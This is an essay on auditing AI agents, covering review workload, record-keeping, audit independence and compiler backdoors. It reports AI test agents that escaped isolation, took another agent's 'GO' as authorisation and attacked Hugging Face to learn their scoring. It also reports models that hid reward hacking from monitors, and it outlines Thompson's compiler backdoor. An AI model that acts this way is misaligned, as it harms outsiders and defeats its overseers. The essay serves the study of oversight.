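An AI agent that investigates a case can present much more evidence than a maze route or a photograph. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested whether such an agent made better decisions than the simpler classifier it was meant to improve on, which scored each transaction for how likely it was to be fraud. The agent, built on the language model Llama 3.3, investigated 60 synthetic transactions with uncertain scores, half of them fraudulent. For each one, it looked up the transaction's details, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts involved, and similar past cases. It then gave a verdict with a written rationale, and Sharma stored every step.

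The agent was right in 39 cases. Labeling every case that the classifier scored 0.5 or higher as fraud would have been right in 43. The agent overruled the classifier eight times and was wrong six times. In one case, a customer sent about 411,567 units of currency to an account that had received money from nine senders. The agent called the classifier's score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders might be suspicious. It then wrongly decided that there was no fraud, because the transaction was more similar to a legitimate past case than to a fraudulent one.

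Sharma concludes that a coherent rationale led to misplaced confidence, but the experiment had no human reviewers, so it did not measure anyone's confidence. It also can't show that agents are generally worse than classifiers. If overruling the classifier were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. Llama 3.3 is also much weaker than the models companies now use for such work. The experiment does show that an agent can document every step, give a sensible-sounding reason and still be wrong, and the experiments on explanations suggest how people would respond to that reason.

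Sharma read the transcripts alongside the correct answers and found that in all eight cases the agent had changed a verdict of fraud to no fraud because a legitimate past case was more similar. A reviewer who saw only one of these rationales would probably have found it reasonable, but someone who read all eight and knew the correct answers could identify the fault and start to correct it.

The agent could also have passed difficult cases to a person, but it never did in 60 investigations. Sharma therefore tried a rule that sent a case to a human reviewer if the agent overruled a clearly high or low classifier score. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. Sharma designed the rule after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new cases. Good writing can't influence the rule, which is an advantage over asking reviewers to judge rationales.

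### Code review under pressure

Unlike participants in an experiment, who have nothing else to do for 15 minutes, programmers review one another's work for years while also trying to finish their own. Their reviewing has changed since AI agents began to write most of the code in some companies. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a "pull request", which colleagues can read, comment on and then approve or refuse. If they approve it, somebody merges the change into the program.

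Approvals alone are weak evidence of how carefully people check. Some coding agents ask a person to approve each command before running it, but Lumbroso observes that the person often has no realistic way to assess the consequences in the time available.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a software company after its chief technology officer asked engineers, in June 2025, to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

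Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did. If a team went from 100 pull requests a month to 200, the number that no human had reviewed would rise from 11 to 64. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment.

However, the proportion of pull requests that the company merged stayed about the same, as did the proportion of changes that developers later undid and the rate of later fixes. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it successfully. A company that could safely review less would save a lot of expensive time.

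But merge and revert rates are poor evidence of how well people review code. We would expect a stable merge rate if code quality and reviewers' care had both stayed the same, but also if both had declined. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, so code with an undiscovered security flaw counts as a success. Some flaws take years to find, and most of the AI-written code in this study was only a few months old when the data ended.

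The number of problems can also grow while the rate stays the same. If developers revert 2% of changes, a company that goes from merging 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 will go from 20 reverts to 40. Review also teaches people how the program works, which neither rate measures. If programmers approve changes without reading them, the company may not notice the lost knowledge until something breaks and nobody knows how to fix it.

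The decline in review may not be universal. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares pull requests by five coding agents with those by people. On average, developers merged the agents' requests faster, but requests from four of the five agents received more comments than human ones. The paper interprets this as more active engagement by reviewers, but that depends on who wrote the comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of the comments there.

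*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that programmers on leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and that people were writing fewer review comments per line. Comments per line is an imperfect measure of review, because AI systems may write longer code for the same job, and longer code does not always need more comments. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

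### The warnings that OpenAI missed

In July 2026, OpenAI had detailed records of what some of its agents were doing, but nobody stopped them before they broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate, but they found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and broke into some of its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

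OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program for their tests worked. Nothing in either account suggests that the agents wanted to do damage for its own sake. According to OpenAI, their scores did not improve.

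The agents wrote much of their reasoning in ordinary English. One agent stopped and wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued, although the authorisation had not come from a person. Anyone reading along would have had good reason to intervene.

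METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. A person spending one minute on each would need nearly 1,200 hours to read them all. OpenAI had built AI monitors to read agents' reasoning and alert staff to anything suspicious, but it had not switched them on for these tests. When it ran them on the records afterwards, they flagged the relevant activity very effectively. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it uses for its released models would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

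That estimate comes from the company whose agents caused the breach, and it concerns an incident that everyone already knew about. A monitor's value also depends on how often it raises false alarms. These may be a serious problem in tests of hacking, where agents are supposed to discuss breaking into things. If a monitor produced 200 alarms a day and only one mattered, staff might soon start dismissing them. Still, even a monitor with many false alarms would have given OpenAI a chance to notice the breach, which it did not have with the monitors off.

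Staff also saw several warning signs without a monitor's help. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, people investigating suspicious network activity traced it to one of the tests and found agents exchanging messages through a shared server. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 and 6 July, the company discovered a serious security breach on the server, took the server offline and blocked the routes it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

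OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Staff had treated each discovery as a security fault, so they asked how to close the gap. If they had also asked why the agents kept looking for gaps, they might have looked for an answer in the written reasoning. This is easy to see in hindsight, and large companies deal with many security faults that lead to nothing. But the information reached different people over six weeks, and nobody had the job of putting it together.

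The incident supports part of the argument that inspectability without trust leads only to unexamined deference, because records that nobody read could not give anyone at OpenAI a reason to stop the tests. But greater trust in the agents would have made things worse. OpenAI needed someone with the authority to end a test who would either read the records or be sent to the right page by an alarm.

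### Giving someone the job

Even an easy check may go unused if nobody is responsible for doing it. Opening one of Theta's sources took a single click, and most participants never did it. Before the main online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Those people opened sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The two groups did different tasks, which could explain some of the gap, but people may well check more when someone is watching them. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues similarly found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to go along with an automated system.

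Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies use this effect through "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick an important piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Between them, the team members must understand the design, how the code behaves and what the results mean, though not everything that happens inside a neural network. If they can't explain the piece, work on it stops until they can. Nobody has yet shown that such audits prevent accidents, but they would at least expose a person who had approved thousands of lines of code without reading them, which an approval rate cannot do.

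Accountability has limits when checking takes a lot of work. The reviewers in He's study were responsible for what they approved, but they had twice as much to approve. A reviewer in that position can work longer, delay everyone else or read less. Threatening to punish reviewers might only encourage them to leave a few comments as proof that they had looked.

The finance manager could have a clerk check 30 randomly chosen payments a day and give her the power to stop the agent. Suppose 1% of payments are wrong. If the clerk recognises every error she sees, she has a 78% chance of finding at least one in a five-day week. If she accepts 68% of the wrong payments in her sample, as people with sources did with Theta's wrong answers, her chance falls to 38%. She should do better with the delivery notes in front of her. At two minutes per payment, the job takes an hour a day if the system attaches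 the notes. If she has to phone the warehouse and wait ten minutes for each one, it takes five hours, and she will be tempted to accept payments without checking them.

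## Why every audit rests on trust in someone

A clerk who compares payments with delivery notes relies on the program that displays the notes. If someone has tampered with that program, she may be comparing payments with forged notes. Her company could hire an expert to read the program's source code, but a program can be corrupt even when its source code is clean. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

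### Clean code and a corrupt program

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into an executable, the long series of instructions that the computer runs. Hardly anyone reads executables, so people who review source code usually assume the compiler translated it faithfully.

A compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol "\v", which stands for a vertical tab. At first, a programmer has to write in the compiler's source code that "\v" means character number 11. Once she has installed a compiler built from that code, she can change the source to define "\v" as "\v". The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each later compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

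Thompson's attack used the same trick:

1. He changed the compiler's source code so that the compiler would recognise Unix's login program and add a secret password while compiling it. He could then log in as any user.
2. He added code that would recognise the compiler itself and insert both changes whenever somebody recompiled it.
3. He compiled this source code, installed the result as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source.

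After that, a reviewer could read every line of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. Recompiling them from the clean source wouldn't help, because the corrupt compiler would put both changes back. Thompson concluded that checking the source, however closely, cannot make untrusted code safe. He suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

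*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Thompson actually launched the attack, although the corrupt compiler never left his employer, Bell Labs. Because of a bug, the compiler grew by one byte each time somebody recompiled it. Its users noticed the extra byte and played with the compiler until they broke the part that copied itself, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what it was. Criminals have since used simpler versions of the idea. In 2015, attackers persuaded programmers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software, which inserted malicious code into the apps they built. A security company estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps.

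### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, developed a defence from an idea by Henry Spencer. Suppose a company suspects its compiler, A, and has A's source code. It also has another compiler, B, that somebody else wrote.

1. The company uses B to compile A's source code. The executable that comes out looks different from A, because B translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
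2. The company uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. It compares the second result with A. If A is honest, the two files should be identical in every bit, because two compilers that do the same job have translated the same source code.

If A contained a hidden change like Thompson's, the second result would lack it and the files would differ. This simple version assumes that A originally compiled itself and always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler extended the method to compilers built with other compilers, gave a formal proof, and tried it on four compilers, including one he had corrupted on purpose.

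The company still has to trust B to do nothing that would affect this comparison, but B can otherwise be slow, full of faults or even malicious. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the company can choose B after the attack has happened.

A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code. Somebody still has to read the source, which may openly do something harmful. The hardware may also be compromised. In 2016, researchers demonstrated a processor that a single employee at a chip factory could have sabotaged.

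The result also depends on how different the two compilers are. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a safe starting point for rebuilding an operating system, ran the check on three systems and got identical files each time. But all three checks used versions of the same compiler, GCC, on systems that shared many other parts. The developers later got the same result with a different compiler. Wheeler welcomes the work but says it increases confidence only somewhat, because the checking systems were so similar.

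A comparison of this kind can establish less about an AI agent. It could confirm that the vendor is running the same model an auditor tested. But a neural network has no source code that states how it will behave, so even when the files match, the auditor can't simply read them to find out.

### Guardians who need guardians

Few customers could carry out Wheeler's check themselves, so most would have to accept a report from someone who had. The sociologist Susan Shapiro studied such arrangements in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987), asking how people can entrust money, health and information to strangers they cannot choose carefully, instruct or supervise. She uses "trust" to include confidence that comes from rules, policing and insurance, which the Yamagishis would call assurance.

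People can try to protect themselves, but each method has limits. They can deal only with people they know, which rules out most banks and insurers. They can write contracts, but a driver who hires a mechanic because she knows nothing about cars can't specify which parts to replace. She can ask him to return the old parts, but she won't know whether they still worked. People can also spread their risks, but this sometimes makes the problem worse. For example, a bank that sells its loans to investors has less reason to lend carefully.

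Most people therefore depend on what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust, which include professional codes, licences, inspectors, auditors and insurance. Investors rely on auditors partly because a company that opened its books to everyone would give away trade secrets. But an investor who can't check the company usually can't check the auditor either. The guardians have information and discretion of their own, so they can abuse their position in the same ways as the people they guard against. When they fail, people often respond by adding another guardian, which Shapiro compares to throwing good money after bad.

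She also notices that companies often volunteer for checks because reassured customers are more likely to buy. The vendor of a payment agent might pay for a certificate to reassure customers. The certificate may still be accurate, but the vendor has a reason to choose an examiner who is easy to satisfy.

Michael Power, an accounting professor, argues that an audit can reassure people without finding much out. In a 1990s book, he argued that auditing had spread through British public life far beyond company accounts. Auditors can't examine all the work of a large hospital or university, so they tend to examine its procedures for controlling that work. The organisation can then pass by keeping its procedures and paperwork in order, even if the work itself is poor. Power called such audits "rituals of verification".

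This could easily happen in the finance office. An auditor might confirm that the company has a policy on reviewing the agent's payments, that the policy names a clerk, and that the clerk signs a form every evening. All of this could be true even if nobody had compared a payment with a delivery note for months.

It is unclear how common such rituals are. In *The audit society*, an essay that looks back on his book of the same name, Power (2000) accepts that many of the book's claims need more empirical support. He also says that researchers have yet to show that the growth of auditing extended beyond the United Kingdom.

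### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

The collapse of Enron, an American energy company, shows how trust in an auditor can fail. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after using a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts year after year. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost one of its best customers by auditing more strictly. No independent body inspected Andersen closely, because the large audit firms mostly reviewed one another.

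In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, and it can fine or ban these audit firms. It inspects the largest ones every year. The Act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Congress's response fits Shapiro's theory well, since it addressed the failure of one guardian by creating another.

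The new board's own inspections were compromised. The audit firm KPMG hired several people from the board, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff used the lists to improve the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme came out after someone inside KPMG reported it. Prosecutors criminally charged several of those involved, and in 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator.

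Congress left oversight of the board to the Commission instead of creating another board to inspect it. The Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget, and it answers to Congress and the courts. These bodies have different interests and can embarrass one another. People outside the official chain also help. Months before Enron collapsed, the investor James Chanos was betting that its shares would fall, and the journalist Bethany McLean asked in *Fortune* magazine how the company made its money. Both found grounds for doubt in Enron's published accounts without needing to trust Andersen.

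It is hard to say how much audits improved after 2002, because nobody can count the frauds that auditors still miss. But the Act did remove part of the reason Andersen had had to please its client, and it gave someone the job of reading auditors' files.

### When the audited system writes the record

Financial auditors can check a company's balance with its bank, but an AI agent may write most of the record its auditors rely on. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. This would be very useful to an auditor if it always revealed what had influenced the decision.

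Experiments show that a model's written reasoning often omits something that influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning included it less than half the time on average. In a separate experiment, models learned to score points by exploiting faults in the scoring, and in most of the tests their reasoning hardly ever included this.

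The models may not have been hiding anything on purpose, since a simple hint can sway an answer without any written reasoning. In other 2025 experiments, including some by METR, models revealed far more when a task was too hard to complete without reasoning in writing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also wrote about the attack clearly enough for OpenAI's monitors to flag it afterwards.

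This suggests that the agent's written reasoning is more useful to the finance manager for detecting long schemes than for checking routine payments. Planning to divert money over several weeks would probably take a lot of written reasoning, so an auditor would have a good chance of finding traces of the plan. But paying an ordinary invoice takes very little reasoning. If the page's familiar layout influenced the decision, the agent could easily leave that out of its one-sentence reason.

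Training can make written reasoning less informative. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported on a model that had learned to pass programming tests by cheating. Its written reasoning often included plans to cheat, which a second model could detect. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever the second flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the first model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. A vendor that selects agents for the reasons in their logs runs a very similar risk.

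An auditor should therefore treat the agent's reasoning like testimony from a witness with a stake in the outcome. It may lead the auditor to evidence they would otherwise have missed, but it can't show by itself that a payment was correct.

### Grading how independent an audit is

An auditor may be independent of the vendor financially but still depend on its technology or its records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore propose to grade the independence of audits instead of simply declaring an auditor independent. Each audit gets a mark from 0 to 3 on three questions:

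| | A mark of 0 | A mark of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A regulator or other third party appoints and pays the auditor |
| What technology do the auditor and the agent share? | The same AI model, instructions and tools | No AI components, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route |
| Who could have altered the evidence? | Anyone, because the evidence is the agent's own account | Not even the agent's provider, because protected hardware produces and signs the records |

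The audit's overall grade is its lowest mark, because an attacker needs only one weak point. A regulator's auditor would score 0 if it ran the same AI model as the agent and relied on the agent's own account. If the vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the mark for shared technology can't be higher than 1. A named person, rather than an AI system, has to sign the final opinion.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an agent much like the one in the finance office, which matches orders, invoices and delivery receipts. They consider four kinds of fault that the agent might miss, including a duplicate invoice and an operator who rewrites the log. They then calculate how likely each audit is to find and report the kind of fault it handles worst, since an attacker would choose that one:

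- An internal team that uses the agent's own model family and ordinary logs has no chance.
- An outside firm that uses the same model family, but has records that reveal tampering, has an 8.9% chance.
- An internal team that uses different technology and records from protected hardware has a 51.6% chance.

By these figures, the manager would gain more from an auditor that uses different technology than from one with a different employer. But the figures follow from assumptions, not from tests of real audits. For example, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the faults missed by an auditor from the same model family are missed by both systems for a common reason, and that an internal team reports only 60% of the faults it finds. With a less generous assumption about different technology, the last figure falls to 30.6%, still well above 8.9%.

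The single grade also hides large differences between audits. Those with a grade of 1 range from no chance to 51.6% in the same calculation, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three marks. They also warn that a record can be authentic but incomplete. They cite a monitoring service that read thousands of public web addresses, where 74 readings stopped at exactly the size limit of about 8 million bytes. A signature on such a reading would prove that nobody had altered it, but the end of the page would still be missing. Each record should therefore state whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

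### Two auditors with the same blind spot

Shared technology is dangerous because it can lead two AI auditors to miss the same violations. Suppose 1,000 payments break the company's rules, and each auditor misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second auditor catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, leaving only 1% undetected.

Now suppose that 8% of the violations are invisible to both auditors, perhaps because both run on a model that a certain kind of forgery fools. Each still misses 10% in total, so each misses another 20 of the 920 violations that it is able to see, or about 2.2%. The share that both miss is

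0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.0804

or about 8%.

| Violations out of 1,000 | Independent misses | 80 invisible to every auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed by one auditor | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by both auditors | 10 | about 80 |
| Missed by three such auditors | 1 | about 80 |

A company that looked only at each auditor's own accuracy could not tell these situations apart. In the second, it could hire a hundred more auditors of the same kind and still miss about 80 violations. Adding a much weaker auditor with different blind spots would help more. If this auditor missed 30% of violations, independently of the first, the two together would miss only 3%.

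But misses are rarely truly independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. Separate human teams also tend to fail on the same hard cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program, all built to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance.

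The company can test for shared blind spots by planting violations. Suppose it plants 100 and each of two auditors misses ten. If the auditors are independent, they should miss about one in common. If they miss the same eight, the second auditor has added very little, catching only two violations that the first missed. The test covers only the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant, so the company should also include real errors found in other ways, such as through supplier complaints.

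### Whether the regress defeats auditing

Some people think that checks of this kind only postpone the problem. Evron (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list exchange about Wheeler's work, objected that the chain of trust could go on forever, "until at some point you take something on blind faith". Applied to audits, the argument is:

1. An audit gives people good reason to rely on a system only if they have good reason to rely on the auditor.
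2. If they audit the auditor, the same question arises about whoever does that.
3. The chain therefore goes on forever or stops at someone whom nobody has checked.
4. So every audit ultimately rests on blind faith.

The third premise leaves out the possibility that people check one another. In the finance office, a supplier complains if the agent doesn't pay, the bank's statement shows where the money went, and the warehouse staff know what arrived. Each of them can expose some false entries by the others, so none of them is entirely unchecked. They could all be wrong, or collude, but that is much less likely than a single false entry in the agent's log.

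The trust that remains after an audit also isn't all equally blind. If someone installs compiler A without checking it, she trusts its makers with everything it might do. After Wheeler's check, she only has to trust that compiler B doesn't share A's hidden fault. Wheeler accepts that nobody can avoid trusting others, just as almost nobody grows all their own food. Thompson's attack worried him because people had no practical way to verify what they were trusting.

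Further checks also cost money. Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust*, a review of Power's book, describes four truck loaders so worried about slacking that they hire a fifth person to watch them. If all five earn the same, the monitor adds 25% to the wage bill, so hiring him makes sense only if the slacking would have cost more than that. The review also quotes Power as saying that one cannot imagine "a society where nothing is trusted and everything checked". If the finance manager expects a second auditor to cost 60,000 euros a year and prevent only 20,000 euros of losses, she should accept the risk and trust the first auditor.

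Auditing is still useful despite this regress, but no audit can remove the need to trust someone. An audit can move trust to someone with less reason to deceive, spread it among several people, or limit it to something that is easier to test. It can also leave the manager worse off if having a certificate leads her to stop checking her 30 payments a day. Before she relies on the certificate, she should find out who paid for the audit, which AI model the auditor used and where the records came from. If the vendor paid for the audit and supplied both the model and the records, she is still trusting the vendor.

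## What AI agents must record, and when a record can replace trust

Suppose the finance manager finds an auditor whom the vendor doesn't pay and who uses different technology from the agent. Hiring him doesn't by itself end her trust in the agent, because it still has discretion that nobody checks or controls. An audit can do the work of trust only if somebody would discover a misuse of that discretion and put it right before it did lasting harm. This requires five things:

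1. The record is complete and tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can alter it without leaving signs.
2. A competent and independent reader examines it.
3. The reader finds the problem in time.
4. Someone has the power to act on the finding.
5. Someone can still undo the harm.

Meeting four of these conditions does not make up for missing the fifth. OpenAI had detailed records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody acted on them in time. If the agent wrongly refuses to pay a supplier, the supplier may notice at once but can't order the payment.

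Whether a record can replace trust also depends on how easily the action can be undone. A log may be enough when an agent overpays a regular supplier, who will deduct the excess from the next bill, but the same log may be nearly useless when the agent pays a criminal who empties the account that evening.

### What a 5% sample catches

Suppose 2 of the agent's 1,000 daily payments are harmful. Reviewers check a random 5% of all payments and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see. Their chance of catching any particular harmful payment is

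0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

or 4%. Over 30 days the agent makes 60 harmful payments, and the chance that the reviewers catch at least one is

1 − 0.96^60 ≈ 0.91

or about 91%. They will therefore probably learn within a month that something is wrong. But on average they will catch only 2.4 of the 60, and the first one they catch will be the 25th. If each harmful payment costs 4,000 euros, the company will have lost 100,000 euros by then.

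Reading the full log is impractical. At two minutes per payment, the sample takes 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, while the full log would take more than 33 hours and require five clerks. They would still recognise only 80% of the harmful payments.

The 91% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers have an independent 80% chance of recognising each harmful payment they review. Suppose instead that there are five kinds of fraud, and reviewers always recognise four of them and never recognise the fifth. If a criminal picks one kind at random and uses it all month, the reviewers' chance of catching anything falls to about 76%. If he picks the kind they can't recognise, a larger sample won't help.

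Sampling can expose a pattern, but it cannot protect the company from a single irreversible act. If the agent sends the company's reserves to a forged account once, the reviewers have a 96% chance of missing that payment. Even if they checked half of all payments, that chance would be 60%.

### Whether anyone can undo the harm

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for undoing an agent's action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person in charge must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log may provide the full record, but having one doesn't enable anyone to restore the earlier state. After a bank transfer, the manager can see how much money went to which account, but she can't get it back without the recipient or the bank.

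Exact restoration is often unnecessary. If a supplier credits an overpayment against the next invoice, the company has lost very little. Waghmare and Sufi therefore sort actions into five classes by how hard they are to undo. R0 is for actions that only read data, R4 includes sending anything to outsiders, and the classes in between separate exact restoration from acceptable compensation. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that AI agents can use, putting 333 in R0 and 115 of the other 203 in R4. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo than the draft labels did.

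Undoing an action can itself do damage. In experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased work that somebody else had added after the agent's edit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on supervising agents, recommends describing "undo" by its consequences, because restoring a file on one computer does not retract a version that the company has already published.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes that agents' systems save their state before any destructive action, so that people can restore it. It acknowledges that this may not work for emails or requests to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

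Delaying an action can sometimes create a chance to undo it. If the bank holds every payment until the following afternoon, a manager who discovers one forgery in the morning can cancel the others in the same batch. Suppliers wait one more day to be paid, unless the agent starts work on each invoice a day earlier.

### What the record must contain

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each of which corresponds to a question that an auditor has to answer.

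| Dimension | Auditor's question | A gap in the invoice agent's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Every payment has an entry, but the entries omit the account number |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that the bank refused a payment of 12,000 euros before the agent sent two of 6,000 |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | The log omits which suppliers are small, so nobody can check the promise to pay them within ten days |
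| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log identifies the agent but not the employee who raised its spending limit |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Anyone with a password can edit old entries |

The two payments of 6,000 euros look ordinary until an auditor learns about the refusal, which suggests the agent was getting around the bank's limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of steps rather than a single action, so the record should preserve in order what the agent retrieved, which policy the system checked and which people it consulted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers should also log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Auditors should treat that material with caution, because an agent's account of its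 own reasoning is often incomplete.

The record should also include the rules that applied when the agent acted. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes "versioned policies" among the requirements for accountability in settings such as power grids. For example, an auditor who examines a March payment in June needs the rules that applied in March.

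Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on four levels. At the lowest, people can change entries without anyone noticing. The second level, an append-only log, prevents them from deleting or reordering entries. The third, a hash-chained log, also gives each entry a short code calculated from the entry and the previous code, so if someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. At the highest level, digital signatures let outsiders verify the record themselves. Signing a log later can't prove that nobody edited it before it was signed.

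None of this protection reveals that an entry was never written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore separates a record's integrity from its completeness. To find an omission, an auditor has to compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't write and that covers every payment, such as the bank statement. If the statement has 1,000 payments and the log has 998, the auditor knows that two entries are missing.

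Zhao also wants companies to make their claims precise before anyone looks at the evidence. "A person approves every payment to a new supplier" is too vague unless the company also specifies the version of the rule, the period, the records, who writes them and how the auditor will decide. One proven violation contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence about every such payment in the period. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

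In Zhao's invented teaching example, an agent emails a document to an outside press address after somebody clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The company's policy requires a separate server to hold an approval that names the recipient and identifies the attachment. The server has no such approval, so this one email contradicts the company's claim. Requiring those details is sensible because an agent could otherwise obtain approval for one document and send another.

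Nian and colleagues measure the delay between a violation and its discovery but leave it out of their definition of auditability, which is an important gap for anyone who hopes auditability can replace trust. Under their definition, a system could be auditable even if violations took a year to discover. That may be acceptable for deciding who was responsible, but not for a company that needs to discover a violation in time to recover its money.

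### Before, during and after an action

According to Nian and colleagues, no single kind of mechanism can provide all five dimensions. They distinguish three, which they call detect, enforce and recover.

"Detect" means inspecting an agent's code and settings before anyone uses it. An inspector might notice, for example, that the code that sends payments doesn't log them. Nian and colleagues report that an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. In 64% of these, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. But security flaws are only indirect evidence about auditability, and automated scans raise many false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as probable false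 positives.

"Enforce" means intercepting actions while the agent is running. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that examines each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, typically adding a delay of 8.3 milliseconds. At that rate it would flag 12 of 1,000 harmless payments a day, which a clerk could check in 24 minutes. These results suggest that keeping good records adds little delay or work. They are weaker evidence of how well Aegis would stop criminals who change their methods after each failure.

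"Recover" means reconstructing events afterwards from whatever evidence survives. One technique gives each agent's writing a hidden statistical pattern, so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote each part of a shared document. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, after researchers removed every label identifying the agents, the rate was only 22% to 24%. No technique can recover an account number that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

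Nian and colleagues gathered all of this evidence with their own tools, and they have not yet fully audited a working system. They make a good case that developers can build the parts of an auditable system at a reasonable cost. It is still unclear how often auditors using those parts together would reach the right verdict.

They also propose an Auditability Card, on which developers would answer six questions about their system. Five correspond to the dimensions, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. In their card for Aegis, they disclose that Aegis records only part of the chain of delegation and can't recover missing logs by itself. The finance manager could ask for such a card before buying an agent.

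### Reasons that a second reader can test

A complete list of actions may not show an auditor why the agent chose one action over another. For important decisions, Lumbroso proposes recording the options, recommendation, rationale, confidence and falsifier, which is the evidence or change of circumstances that would change the recommendation.

Suppose a supplier charges 56 euros each for 100 chairs, but the price on the purchase order is 50 euros. The agent's record might look like this:

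| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Options | A: pay the full 5,600 euros. B: pay 5,000 euros and query the other 600. C: pay nothing until the supplier replies. |
| Recommendation | B, by the invoice agent, version 4.2 |
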